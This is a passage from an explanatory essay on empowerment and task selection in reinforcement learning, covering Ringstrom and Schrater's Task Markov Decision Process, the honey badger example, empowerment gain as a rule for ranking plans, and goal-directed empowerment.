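where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later steps, and α and β set the importance of variety in actions and in the states that follow them. Neither this formula nor empowerment includes a task. But empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, whereas the maximum occupancy principle adds it if β is above zero. An agent that follows the principle can therefore be attracted to noise it cannot control. It also values actually doing different things, while empowerment depends only on what the agent could do.

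Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested both in a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agents used energy as they moved and had to eat to stay alive. With a horizon of five, the empowerment agent alternated between the middle of a room and a food source. The maximum occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms and went straight to the food when its energy was low. In a second world, the agents controlled a cart with a pole attached. The maximum occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side. The empowerment agent, with a horizon of three, kept the pole close to upright and moved predictably, much like an agent rewarded only for staying alive.

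Waiting in the middle of a room is clearly positioning. Going for food can also be explained as keeping options open, since an agent without energy can't move, though it looks more like pursuing a task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard the empowerment agent's limited repertoire as a weakness because they think variety is the point of behaviour. Someone who wants a system to stand by until it receives instructions might prefer a limited repertoire.

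In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an open-ended game. Players start with four elements, such as water and fire, and can combine them to make up to 720 objects. They tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more objects. This tendency disappeared in a version without recognizable meanings, which suggests that players used real-world knowledge to judge what would be useful later.

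The finding supports the idea that people value options before they know how they will use them. But "empowerment" in this study refers to how many further objects a player can expect to make, not to channel capacity. The game had also already given the players the task of making new objects. They chose the objects that left them best placed to continue, but the study does not show that a preference for options led them to take up the task.

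## What counts as a task when the world is modelled as linked state spaces

Thomas Ringstrom developed a third reply to the objection, in which tasks come from the agent's model of the world instead of from the measure. His *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) describes an agent that has no reward signal but does have bodily needs, and can get trapped in an absorbing state if it fails to plan for them. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) generalised the account in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that an agent can work out what tasks there are from a model that keeps its position, body and possessions in separate but linked state spaces. The agent would then rank these tasks by empowerment gain.

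### Goals, constraints and the chance of success

Ringstrom and Schrater express a task's goal and constraints as functions. Their Task Markov Decision Process has five parts:

- a set of states, X;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition kernel, P;
- a goal function, f_g(x, a), the probability that taking action a in state x achieves the goal;
- a constraint function, f_c(x, a), the probability that taking action a in state x violates no constraint.

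Both functions take values from 0 to 1. A constraint value of 1 means the action is safe, and a value of 0 means it certainly breaks a constraint, as walking into a fire would. This decision process has goals and constraints instead of the reward function in the standard Markov decision process of reinforcement learning.

The agent tries to achieve the goal before it violates anything. Write κ(x) for the highest probability of doing so from state x. It satisfies

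κ(x) = max over a of f_c · [ f_g + (1 − f_g) · Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

where f_g and f_c are the two functions' values for action a in state x, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The factor f_c is the probability that the action violates no constraint. Inside the brackets, the first term is the probability that the action achieves the goal now, and the second is the probability that it doesn't but the agent succeeds later.

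Suppose an animal is one move from a lake and its goal is to drink. At the lake, drinking always achieves the goal, but there is a 10% chance of a crocodile attack, which counts as a violation. So κ at the lake is 1 × 0.9, or 0.9. The animal can get there by a path or across a ford. The path carries a 5% risk of a violation. If no violation occurs, it leads to the lake 80% of the time and into a fire the other 20%. The animal cannot achieve its goal in the fire, so κ is 0 there. The path therefore gives 0.95 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0), or 0.684. The ford carries a 20% risk of a violation but otherwise always leads to the lake, which gives 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The animal should therefore take the ford, and κ at the starting point is 0.72.

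If several actions give the same probability of success, a further equation selects the quickest. Because time only breaks ties, the agent would make a detour of a thousand steps to raise its chances from 0.72 to 0.73. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their method encourages overly cautious behaviour and are working on a version with a better-calibrated attitude to risk.

The solution is a skill because it includes a rule for when to stop. The agent stops when it succeeds, violates a constraint, or enters a state from which the goal is impossible. Ringstrom and Schrater also compute the probability of each ending at each place and time. For the animal at the ford, the probabilities are 0.20 for an immediate violation, 0.08 for a violation at the lake one move later, and 0.72 for success at the lake one move later. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for a violation, a designer would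 get a single value of 0.44. A route that succeeded 44% of the time and otherwise ended harmlessly would have the same value, even though it is much safer. This loss of information is one of Ringstrom and Schrater's main complaints about reward.

The recursion for κ is closer to reward maximization than the phrase "reward-free" suggests, because giving an agent a reward of f_g f_c at each step and multiplying all later rewards by (1 − f_g) f_c produces the same κ. The question of where rewards come from therefore also applies to goal functions. For the choice of tasks, the more important part of the theory is its procedure for deriving goal functions from a model of the world.

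### The honey badger

Ringstrom and Schrater's main example is a honey badger that has to take honey and flowers to a friend in the north-east corner of a map. Mountains block the way, and the badger needs a key to open the door in the pass. A sleeping bear guards the key. The badger also loses water as it travels and dies if it becomes too dehydrated, but it can drink at a lake.

The badger's position on the map is the base space, the state space that its actions change directly. Two higher-level spaces change only through events in another space. One is the badger's hydration level, and the other is a string of three binary digits that records progress with the items, with the third digit showing whether the badger has the key. Each higher-level space has its own transition kernel and its own "actions", such as *hydrate*, *dehydrate* or *flip the third digit*, which the badger cannot choose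 directly because it can only choose what to do on the map.

The affordance function connects the spaces. Written F(α | x, a), it gives the probability that action a at base-space state x causes the higher-level changes α. Drinking at the lake causes *hydrate*, while walking across a field causes *dehydrate* and flips no digits. If y is the level of hydration and σ is the string of digits, the whole world follows

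P(σ′, y′, x′ | σ, y, x, a) = Σ P(σ′ | σ, α_σ) P(y′ | y, α_y) F(α_σ, α_y | x, a) P(x′ | x, a, ζ(σ))

where the sum runs over the possible higher-level changes. The last factor moves the badger on the map. F determines which changes its action causes elsewhere, and the first two factors apply those changes to its items and its hydration. The function ζ, which Ringstrom and Schrater call a mode function, makes the influence run the other way as well. It keeps the mountain door closed until the digit for the key is 1, and then opens it.

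The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for the fact that certain states enable an agent to do certain actions. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into reinforcement learning, where an agent can plan faster if it considers only the actions feasible in each state. The badger's ability to drink at the lake is an affordance in this sense. Ringstrom and Schrater's function also specifies how drinking affects the rest of the badger's world.

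### Reading tasks off the model

The agent derives its goals from the affordance function in four steps.

1. It identifies the default changes. Almost everywhere on the badger's map, an action lowers hydration and leaves the items as they were.
2. It lists the exceptions. Every combination of a base-space state, an action and a non-default change becomes a separate goal. Two lakes give two goals, even if their water is equally good.
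3. It sets the goal function for each exception equal to the affordance function. If picking flowers at a certain patch works 60% of the time, the goal function is 0.6 for picking at that patch and 0 everywhere else.
4. It solves the recursion for each goal to get a skill. While solving for one goal, it treats the events that would achieve the others as constraints, so the skill for fetching honey does not involve picking flowers on the way.

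Drinking is a task for the badger because it changes hydration in a way that most actions do not, so no designer has to assign a reward to the lake.

The last step also makes planning easier. Since only default changes happen on the way to a goal, the agent can predict the effect of a skill on its body from how long the skill takes. Suppose the honey is seven moves away and hydration falls by one unit per move. A badger that sets out with 12 units arrives with 5, but one that sets out with 6 dies on the way. The agent combines the travel times with the kernels of the other spaces into a goal kernel, which is a transition kernel whose actions are whole skills. It can then search through sequences of skills without solving a new problem for each level of hydration.

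Ringstrom and Schrater ran this search with the badger moving in the intended direction 95% of the time. In the plan they show, the badger fetches the key, the honey and the flowers, and drinks at the lake along the way. The plan has a 0.3 probability of completing the errand and a 0.7 probability of violating a constraint. They also show two failed branches of the search, one where the badger chooses a goal that makes the errand impossible to complete and another where it dies of dehydration.

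The plan includes drinking because the badger would not survive the errand without it. The goals that the procedure derives from the affordance function are separate events, such as taking the key or drinking, and don't include the errand itself. Ringstrom and Schrater supplied the requirement to combine some of these events into a delivery, and the rule that the badger must get the key first so that the smell of honey and flowers doesn't wake the bear. A designer could also choose other combinations. Three binary digits have eight settings, and any non-empty set of those settings could count as success, which allows 255 different goals even without rules about order.

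In *Jump Operator Planning*, Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020) described a task as a set of sub-goals with rules about their order, such as finishing all the purple ones before the orange ones. A string of binary digits recorded which sub-goals the agent had completed, and a "grounding function" assigned each sub-goal to a state and action on the map. The designer started with the sub-goals and then placed them in the world. The 2025 procedure starts with what each state and action causes, which is an advance for an agent that has to find its own goals, but someone must still say which combination of events the agent should bring about.

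The procedure can also miss things the agent needs to do. Ringstrom and Schrater state a theorem that the skills it produces are enough to find a solution, if one exists, when the goal lies in a higher-level space that only the agent's interventions can change. Possession of a key meets this condition because it does not change on its own. But the badger's hydration falls with time, so the theorem does not cover the whole of its problem.

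The procedure can miss places the agent needs to visit. In another of Ringstrom and Schrater's examples, an agent would overheat if it walked straight to its goal through a hot region. It has to enter a cold region, cool down, and return to the hot region nearer the goal before it freezes. Cooling is the default everywhere in the cold region, so the procedure lists none of the squares there as a goal, although the agent must visit one to survive. Ringstrom and Schrater can solve the problem by giving the agent a skill for reaching every square on the map, but this makes the search much larger. They leave finding a smaller set of skills to future research.

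### What makes a place a lake

So far, the affordance function refers only to positions, and the badger's goal is to drink at a particular square. Ringstrom and Schrater add *feature functions* so that an agent can use more general descriptions. They split the affordance function into two parts:

F(α | x, a) = Σ H(α | ψ) H(ψ | x, a)

Here ψ is a set of features, and the sum runs over the possible sets. H(ψ | x, a) gives the features of a state and action, and H(α | ψ) gives the changes those features cause. If a pond contains water 70% of the time, and drinking water always rehydrates the badger, then drinking at the pond rehydrates it with probability 0.7.

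With this addition, "lake" can mean a place where the agent can rehydrate. When the badger moves to a new map, it has to find the lakes but can keep what it knows about drinking. A lake might rehydrate a badger but rust a robot, so the tasks available at the same spot depend on which state spaces the agent has and how the features affect them.

An agent can also reason about a task in a higher-level space without a map. If it has to get the key before the honey and already has the honey but not the key, it has failed wherever it is. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that the probability of success in the higher-level space alone, calculated as if the agent could choose its higher-level actions freely, is at least as high as the probability in the full world. A task that is impossible in the higher-level space is therefore impossible in the full world. The converse doesn't hold, because a task's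 rules may be consistent but require the agent to go somewhere it can't reach.

Higher-level spaces can also affect one another, so tasks can build on other tasks. In one example, an agent picks up passengers at two hotels and takes them to the airport. Completing the three parts of the job adds a dollar to its wealth and resets the record of its progress, so it can start again. After ten jobs it can buy a ticket to a club, which opens the door to where its friends are. The complete plan has 32 steps, 30 for the jobs and two for getting into the club. If the agent treats a whole job as one action, the plan has only 12 steps. A search over the three parts of the job would have 3³⁰ possible sequences for reaching ten dollars, or about 206 trillion. With the whole job added as a fourth action, the search needs only ten steps and has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million.

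Driving passengers to the airport matters in this model because it changes the agent's wealth, and wealth matters because it lets the agent into the club. This explains the job better than a reward of one dollar would, since it includes what the dollar is for. But the reasons have to end somewhere. The model represents entering the club as another change of state, and nothing in that representation makes entering more worthwhile than staying outside with ten dollars.

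### Reward as a definition of a task

Many researchers would instead say that a task is a reward function. They can appeal to the *reward hypothesis*, the view that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of this idea by separating what a task is from how to convey it to a learning agent. In their example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get an agent, Bob, to learn it. On this view, the reward function is Alice's way of expressing the task, and it can fail to do so.

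Ringstrom illustrates another limitation of reward with a video game in which a player can carry at most 999 units of money. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a separate value function for each objective, a designer might treat wealth as one objective and add up the money the agent earns. If a player with 990 units earned 20 more, the total would be 1,010, but the purse would hold only 999. If the player then spent 500, the total would be 510 and the purse would hold 499. A state space for wealth can include the limit. It also makes the current balance available to the rest of the model, so the agent can earn money in one task and spend it in another.

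The same applies to hydration. An animal whose hydration is 5, 5 and 5 on three successive days has the same total as one whose hydration is 10, 5 and 0, but the total doesn't show that the second animal died when its hydration reached 0.

These examples show that an agent needs to keep track of certain facts, but not that it must do without reward. A designer could add the contents of the purse to the state and define a reward on the enlarged state space. The state would record the limit, and the reward would determine what to do with the money. Ringstrom and Schrater's theory omits the reward, which would also determine how much the agent cares about being rich.

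### Sets and rankings of behaviour

Abel and colleagues considered three definitions of a task that are more general than a single goal. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In a partial ranking of policies, someone might rate some excellent, some good and some bad, and have no view about the rest. A ranking of trajectories can depend on how the agent reaches a goal, such as whether it does so safely and within thirty steps. They proved that for each definition there are tasks that no reward function can express if the reward depends only on the current step.

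The following case has the same structure as one of their examples. A guard walks between two doors and can lock each door or leave it open. The employer accepts any policy except leaving both open. Suppose a reward function makes the three acceptable policies equally good. Leaving the first door open must then earn as much as locking it, since the guard may do either while the second door is locked. The same is true of the second door. Leaving both open therefore earns as much as the other policies, so the reward function does not express the task.

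Linked state spaces can express it with a higher-level space that records which doors are open. The goal is to finish the round, and the constraint function is 0 whenever both doors are open. The three acceptable policies then succeed with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. A reward function could do the same on the enlarged space by penalizing the guard whenever both doors are recorded as open, so the solution comes from recording the relevant fact, as it did with the purse.

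Another example from Abel and colleagues creates a problem for the Task Markov Decision Process. A small grid has a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, the definition doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stays at the start forever, because neither is optimal. Abel and colleagues think an account of tasks should let us tell which is worse. The probability κ doesn't, since both agents reach the goal with probability 0. Ringstrom and Schrater's separate record of violations shows that only one agent entered the fire, but an agent choosing a policy to maximize κ doesn't use this record.

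### Automata and what an agent could do

A task can also be an automaton, a device that moves between a finite number of internal states as events occur. The best-known version is the reward machine, which assigns rewards according to the agent's history. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts reward machines with temporal logic, in which a designer states what should happen without specifying rewards. A formula for the badger might require it to eventually make the delivery and not take the honey until it has the key. Temporal logic can also express requirements that never end, such as returning to the lake again and again. Neither reward machines nor a single Task Markov Decision Process, which stops at the first success, can express these.

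The badger's string of binary digits works like an automaton, since it changes only when the badger does something relevant. Ringstrom and Schrater object that such devices are static, whereas an animal's body changes while it is doing other things. This is a difference of degree, because an automaton that updates at every step could count down a fixed supply of water. It would be less suitable if the badger lost water at random, and unwieldy if the designer added temperature, wealth and hunger to it. Separate spaces with their own kernels are easier to change and reuse.

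Some instructions concern what the agent is able to do, rather than what it does, such as an instruction that it should always be able to return to its starting point. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), and suggest a reward that depends on how well the agent could perform certain other tasks from its present state. Confusingly, they call each of these other tasks an "affordance". A designer could express the same instruction in the Task Markov Decision Process by first computing the probability of returning from each state, then setting the constraint function to 0 wherever that probability is 0. Unlike empowerment, this instruction protects one specified option.

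None of these definitions is best for every purpose. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by asking which rankings of policies each could express. They found that each of five approaches, including reward machines and temporal logic, can express a task that the other four cannot. They suspect that the most expressive approaches are too hard to optimize in general. The Task Markov Decision Process, which came later, suits goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, but it is awkward for goals that are a matter of degree, such as making as much money as possible. A designer could use the amount of money, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the goal function, but the function would then amount to a reward and no longer be the probability of an event.

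### A list without an order

Ringstrom and Schrater do answer a critic who thinks that tasks cannot exist without rewards. Once the state spaces and the affordance function are specified, an agent can calculate which events are available as goals, how likely it is to achieve each one and what else will happen on the way, so two agents with the same model would derive the same list.

The list is long, however, and every entry has the same status. In the library and the armoury, there is a separate task for taking each of the eight books and each of the eight weapons. If the model includes the light switch, flicking it is a task too. The procedure doesn't distinguish changes that help the agent from changes that harm it. Suppose the badger's map also includes a salt lake, where drinking dehydrates the animal faster than walking does. This is a non-default change, so drinking there becomes a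 goal with its own skill, just as drinking fresh water does.

A constraint could rule out the salt lake, but most of the constraints don't come from the affordance function. The agent may be able to work out from the transition kernels that death is an absorbing state, but Ringstrom and Schrater specified the fire on the map and the rule about the bear when they set up the problem. They also chose to give the badger a space for hydration. Whether such choices already favour some tasks over others is a separate question.

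A thirsty badger between the two lakes therefore has at least two tasks, and it knows how to carry out both. To prefer the fresh water, it needs a way to compare its life after drinking from each lake. Ringstrom and Schrater propose comparing how much empowerment it would have.

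## How a gain in empowerment selects a task

The thirsty badger can predict how each lake will affect its hydration. To choose between them by empowerment, it has to calculate empowerment over enough moves for hydration to affect its options. Just after drinking salt water, the badger can still walk in every direction, so its empowerment over the next three moves is the same as after drinking fresh water. The difference appears only later, when the badger runs out of water far from the lake.

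Looking further ahead one action at a time soon becomes impractical. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million sequences of ten actions, and about 95 trillion of twenty. On an open grid without noise, a program can avoid most of this work, because only 841 squares lie within twenty steps and it can list them directly. But if the actions are noisy, each sequence has its own probabilities of ending in each state, and the usual calculation of channel capacity must consider every sequence. Ringstrom and Schrater say that this growth confines empowerment over single actions to short distances and times, so they compute it over skills instead.

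### Treating skills as actions

To treat a skill as a single choice, an agent has to know where and when the skill will end, and what condition its body and possessions will then be in. The goal kernel combines these predictions. Let x be the agent's position, z its higher-level states taken together, and o a skill that it starts at time t. The probability that the skill runs for τ steps and leaves the agent at x′ with higher-level states z′ is

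G(z′, x′, t + τ + 1 | z, x, t, o) = Σ P(z′ | z_f, α) P(x′ | x_f, a) ρ(z_f | z, τ) η(α, a, x_f, τ | x, o)

Here η is the probability that the skill ends after τ steps at position x_f, with a final action a that causes the higher-level changes α. The factor ρ is the probability that the higher-level states have changed from z to z_f by then. Only default changes happen during these steps, so the agent can calculate ρ by applying the default transition kernel τ times. The first two factors apply the effects of the final action, which takes one more step. The sum runs over all the ways the skill could end at that time.

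Suppose a badger with 6 units of water sets out for a lake and loses one unit per move. It sometimes slips, so it has a 0.8 probability of arriving after three moves with 3 units left and a 0.2 probability of arriving after five with 1 left. Drinking takes one more step and refills it to 12 units either way. The goal kernel therefore gives a 0.8 probability that the badger will be at the lake with 12 units after four steps, and a 0.2 probability that this will take six. A second skill can start from either outcome, so the agent can predict the effects of a long plan without simulating every move again.

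Empowerment over n skills is then

E_n(G | s) = max over p(o₁, …, oₙ) of I(O; S′, T′ | s)

where s is the agent's full state, O is the sequence of skills, S′ is the full state after the last of them, and T′ is the time at which it ends. This is the same channel capacity as before, with skills in place of actions and the goal kernel in place of the transition kernel. An agent with ten skills has 1,000 sequences of three to consider, even if each skill takes forty moves.

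Measuring empowerment over skills instead of single actions also changes what counts as an outcome. Only the places where skills end count, so empty ground adds nothing, whereas with single actions every square in a field is a separate outcome. This removes some trivial outcomes, although a light switch still counts if the modeller has given it a state space.

Including the time has the opposite effect. Suppose a badger can go straight to the lake and fill up by step ten, or go somewhere else first and fill up by step thirty. It ends in the same condition both times, but the formula counts these as two outcomes, so being able to fill up later adds to the badger's empowerment.

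### Choosing a plan by its gain

Ringstrom and Schrater propose that an agent should compare plans by how much empowerment each would add. A plan μ is a sequence of skills, and s_μ is the state it leads to. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

E_n(G | s_μ) − E_n(G | s)

This difference is the empowerment gain, which they also call valence. The horizon n is the number of skills over which the agent calculates empowerment, and it can differ from the number of skills in the plan.

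For example, a thirsty agent is in a valley and has a horizon of one skill. It can survive four errands, each with a different result: drinking at the lake, visiting a viewpoint, gathering honey and picking flowers. There is no noise, so these four options give it 2 bits of empowerment. A key lies further away, but the agent would die of thirst if it went to get the key now. After one drink, it could fetch the key and open a door to another valley, where four more errands are possible. That drink would also provide enough water for any later errand.

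| Plan | Options afterwards | Empowerment afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, then fetch the key | 8 | 3 bits | +1 bit |
| Drink | 5 | 2.32 bits | +0.32 bits |
| Look at the view | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Fetch the key without drinking | None | 0 bits | −2 bits |

An agent that follows the rule drinks and then fetches the key, although it gets no reward for either. Drinking itself brings a small gain because it makes the key reachable, which adds a fifth option. The key is worth fetching because of what lies behind the door. In Ringstrom and Schrater's search, the agent would discard the fatal plan before comparing gains because the agent could not survive the journey, but the rule would also exclude that plan.

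The same calculation settles the choice between the two lakes. If salt water left the agent too dry for two of its four errands, it would have two options afterwards, or 1 bit. Drinking salt water would then have a gain of −1 bit, against +0.32 bits for fresh water. The agent derives both tasks from the affordance function, but the gain in empowerment ranks drinking fresh water higher.

Subtracting the agent's present empowerment does not affect the ranking of plans, because the same amount is subtracted from each. The agent would make the same choice by comparing 3, 2.32, 2 and 0 bits. Subtracting is useful for deciding whether to act at all, since staying as it is gives the agent a gain of zero.

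Under this rule, a large enough gain in empowerment can also outweigh a risk of death. Suppose that the trip to the key carries a 20% chance of death even after a drink. The agent still goes, because its expected empowerment afterwards is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if it stayed at the lake. If the key led to 1,024 options, or 10 bits, the agent would accept a 75% chance of death, because a quarter of 10 is 2.5. The agent accepts such risks because death scores zero bits, which is the lowest possible score but only a finite distance below the alternatives.

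The gain from a task also depends on the horizon. With a horizon of three skills, the agent could drink, fetch the key and run an errand beyond the door in one sequence. Those results would already count towards its empowerment at the start, so fetching the key would add less. With a very long horizon, most states from which the agent can still reach water would have similar empowerment, as they did with single actions. The selection rule does not determine how many skills ahead the agent should look.

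### What a key is worth

An agent can also use empowerment gain to value a single feature of its situation, without making a plan. Ringstrom and Schrater define the value of holding a key as

V(key) = E_n(G | s with the key) − E_n(G | s without the key)

Everything else about the state, including the agent's position and hydration, is the same in both terms. In the valley, the key is worth log₂ 8 − log₂ 5, or 0.68 bits, to an agent that has just drunk. If the agent is too thirsty to survive the walk to the door, it has four options with or without the key, so the key is worth nothing. A reward for holding the key would be the same in both cases unless the designer made it depend on thirst.

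A key's value can depend on what else the agent has. If the door had two locks, the first key would add nothing by itself because the door would stay shut, and the second would add the full value once the agent had the first. An agent that valued the keys one at a time could therefore collect neither. It would find the plan that collects both if it compared whole plans and considered plans that long.

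Ringstrom and Schrater show the effect of a key in a gridworld with a locked door. They map the agent's empowerment from every square with and without the key, holding two of its internal states at level 12, and subtract one map from the other. They do this over single actions and again over the goal kernel, with a horizon of 3.

The key raises empowerment over single actions only on squares near the door. From anywhere else, the agent can't get through the door in three moves, so the key doesn't change where it could end up. The key raises empowerment over the goal kernel on every square. Without it, the agent can perform only one task, so its empowerment is zero everywhere. The key lets it perform more, and distance matters much less because each skill includes the walk to its goal.

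According to Ringstrom and Schrater, this lets an agent make value judgements that depend on its context. The maps show that an agent can detect a key's usefulness from much further away when it counts skills rather than single actions. But three skills can take far more moves than three actions, so the comparison is not between equal distances. An agent that counted single actions over a long enough horizon would presumably also detect the key's usefulness from across the map, but with much more computation. Because Ringstrom and Schrater scale the maps so that the highest value is 1, the maps show where the key matters but not how many bits it is worth.

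The result is less informative than it looks because empowerment without the key is zero. Subtracting zero changes nothing, so the map of the gain over skills has the same shape as the map of empowerment with the key. Any object that made a second task possible from every square would also have produced a gain across the map.

The agent in these maps also makes no choice, since it has the key in one version of the world and lacks it in the other. This tests the formula for the key's value but not the rule for selecting plans. A harder test would offer several keys, some of them to empty rooms, with a limited supply of water, and record which key the agent fetched. Even success would show only that the rule works in a small world whose state spaces somebody had already chosen.

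### The self-preserving agent

Ringstrom had already used empowerment gain to choose goals in the Self-Preserving Agent, an agent with bodily needs that he described in 2022. For each policy, the agent calculates an operator that maps a starting state and time to the states and times at which the policy could end. This operator was a forerunner of the goal kernel. The agent uses these operators to forecast what will happen to its body, then compares sequences of policies by their valence and chooses the one with the greatest gain.

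Ringstrom presents the agent as a proof of principle that a flexible system can preserve itself without a reward signal. He concludes that it will seek freedom and avoid internal states of death, and describes its self-preservation as "predictive and anticipatory". The agent behaves this way because it would have no empowerment if it died, and very little if it were badly dehydrated and far from water, since few of its skills would still succeed. Plans that lead to either condition score poorly, so the agent has a reason to drink before it is in danger.

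This is good evidence that self-preserving behaviour does not require reward, but it is not evidence that animals choose this way, or that the method works better than reward in a world much richer than the model. Self-preservation also follows from the scoring rather than from a fixed rule, so the agent in the valley would knowingly take a 20% risk of death for three more options.

The proposal led to a dispute over whether such an agent maximizes expected utility. A reader who shared Ringstrom's paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, took it to refute the idea that highly capable agents tend towards maximizing expected utility. Another reader objected that rewards and utilities are different concepts, so an agent could do without reward and still maximize expected utility. The reply was that one cannot represent an agent that always seeks empowerment as maximizing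 some quantity over its lifetime.

For a single choice, the objector is right, because the agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of a number attached to the resulting state, as an expected-utility maximizer does. But over a lifetime, an agent's gains in empowerment add up to its final empowerment minus its initial empowerment. If its empowerment goes from 2 bits to 3 and then to 5, for example, its gains are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. An agent that starts with 2 bits and eventually dies therefore has a total gain of −2 bits however it lived, as long as its model of the world stays the same. So the agent cannot be maximizing its total gain over a life that is certain to end in death. An agent could instead maximize the sum of its empowerment at each moment, but it might then choose differently from one that compares plans by what they lead to.

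### The cost of finding a plan

Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge three technical limits that each affect the choice of tasks. The first is that the search for a plan can still take exponential time. Skills shorten the sequences, but each skill added to a plan multiplies the number of possible sequences. An agent with 20 skills has 3.2 million possible plans of five skills. If it also calculated empowerment with a horizon of three at the end of each plan, it would have to consider 8,000 further sequences each time, or 25.6 billion in all. Discarding impossible plans early reduces the work, and Ringstrom and Schrater expect smaller sets of skills and better rules for discarding plans to help further. For now, the agent can compare gains only among the plans it has time to examine.

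Another limit is that the individual skills are too cautious, but the selection rule can favour a dangerous plan if the expected gain is high enough. The badger might choose an errand that will probably kill it, then go far out of its way to make that errand slightly safer. A fix would need to calibrate risk better in both the skills and the choice between plans.

The remaining limit, which matters in noisy worlds, is that the search produces an open-loop plan, fixing the whole sequence of skills in advance. A closed-loop plan would let the agent choose each skill after seeing how the previous one ended. Suppose the badger usually has enough water after the trip to the key to go straight to the door, but one trip in five takes so long that the badger must drink again first. An open-loop plan has to include the second drink every time or never, while a closed-loop plan would include it only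 after a slow trip.

The theorem says that tree search will find an optimal plan if the agent has a skill for every position and final action, but it applies only to worlds without noise. Ringstrom and Schrater leave closed-loop plans for noisy worlds to future research. An agent could make a new plan after each skill, which would help in practice. But its initial calculation would still not allow for later changes of course, so it would underestimate the gains from plans that depend on adapting to events.

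### Ringstrom's answer to the objection

Ringstrom has treated the choice of goals as a central use of the measure since 2022. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, he argued that reward maximization is not sufficient for open-ended agency because the control problems are too complex. He suggested that hierarchical empowerment "might be particularly powerful for generating goals" for agents that keep learning throughout their lives.

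In their 2025 paper, Ringstrom and Schrater raise an objection to their own proposal, that replacing rewards with tasks seems only to replace the question of where rewards come from with the question of where goals and constraints come from. They answer that an agent can justify its goals with the same goal kernel it uses for planning, so no designer has to supply a separate list of what is valuable. The kernel represents what the agent can bring about, and empowerment computed over the kernel measures how much each result would add to what the agent can bring about later.

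They contrast this with a utility function, which in their view assigns value without explaining it. If a designer gives an agent 10 points for a key, the agent has no way to work out why the key matters. An agent that computes empowerment gain can find that the key opens a door with four errands behind it. If somebody removes the door, the gain disappears and so does the reason for fetching the key. Ringstrom and Schrater define an agent by this capacity to work out what a thing does for a system built like itself and to treat the answer as a reason to act. They also say that a thing's value can change as the agent acquires new skills and state spaces. This fits the view they cite from psychology and decision research that people construct their preferences in context instead of having a fixed set.

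This is a substantial answer to the objection that counting options gives no reason to do anything in particular. An agent has a reason, based on its own model, to drink, fetch the key and avoid the salt lake. The answer works best for tasks that help with other tasks. It gives no reason to prefer one of two plans that leave equally many options, or to use an option once the agent has it.

Ringstrom and Schrater have not eliminated the need for a starting point either. In their theory, the agent should fetch the key because it will then control more of what happens, but there is no further reason why it should want that control, just as a designer who awards 10 points for a key has no further reason for doing so. The advantage over the designer's approach is that one general aim replaces a separate reward for each object, and an agent can apply it to objects that nobody anticipated. Ringstrom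 and Schrater also leave room for a different starting point. They show how to attach rewards to the results of skills, so that a designer could weight each task by its importance, and they offer empowerment as a way for the agent to supply the weights itself.

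## Leaving the choice of task to a person or a set of goals

Empowerment does not have to determine the task if something else does. A delivery robot gets its errands from its owner and needs only a good way of carrying them out. Some researchers give the agent a goal and use empowerment to influence how it pursues that goal. Others have the agent increase the empowerment of a person, who then decides what to do with the additional options.

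### Keeping options open on the way to a goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani took the first approach. Their goal-directed empowerment is the channel capacity that remains when an agent also has to do well enough at a goal:

E(s; Q̄) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄

Q(s, A) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence A and then acts as well as possible. Q̄ is the lowest average it may accept.

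Suppose an agent loses one unit of reward per step until it reaches its goal, and its four actions lead to four different squares. Two are 4 steps from the goal and two are 6 steps away. With no minimum on expected reward, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment and an average distance of 5 steps. If the average must be no more than 4.5 steps, the agent has to move to the nearer squares 75% of the time, which leaves 1.81 bits. If the average must be 4, the agent can use only the two nearer squares and has 1 bit.

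To compute the measure, Catenacci Volpi and Polani add a term to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that shifts probability towards sequences with a high Q. A parameter, µ, sets the term's weight. When µ is zero, the result is ordinary empowerment, and when it is very large, only the best ways of reaching the goal remain.

An agent that always moved to where this measure was highest might never reach its goal, because the measure counts the options that are good enough but not how good each one is. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore use a separate rule for behaviour, which scores each action by both the reward and the empowerment it leads to, with µ again setting the balance.

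In one gridworld test of the rule, on a nine-by-nine grid where moves went sideways 20% of the time, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits when µ was zero. The action sequences that achieved it fell an average of 1.78 units of reward short of the best possible. Both figures dropped towards zero as µ rose. At µ = 128, the agent behaved optimally and had almost no empowerment on most squares, although four squares kept about 0.4 bits because several routes from them were good enough.

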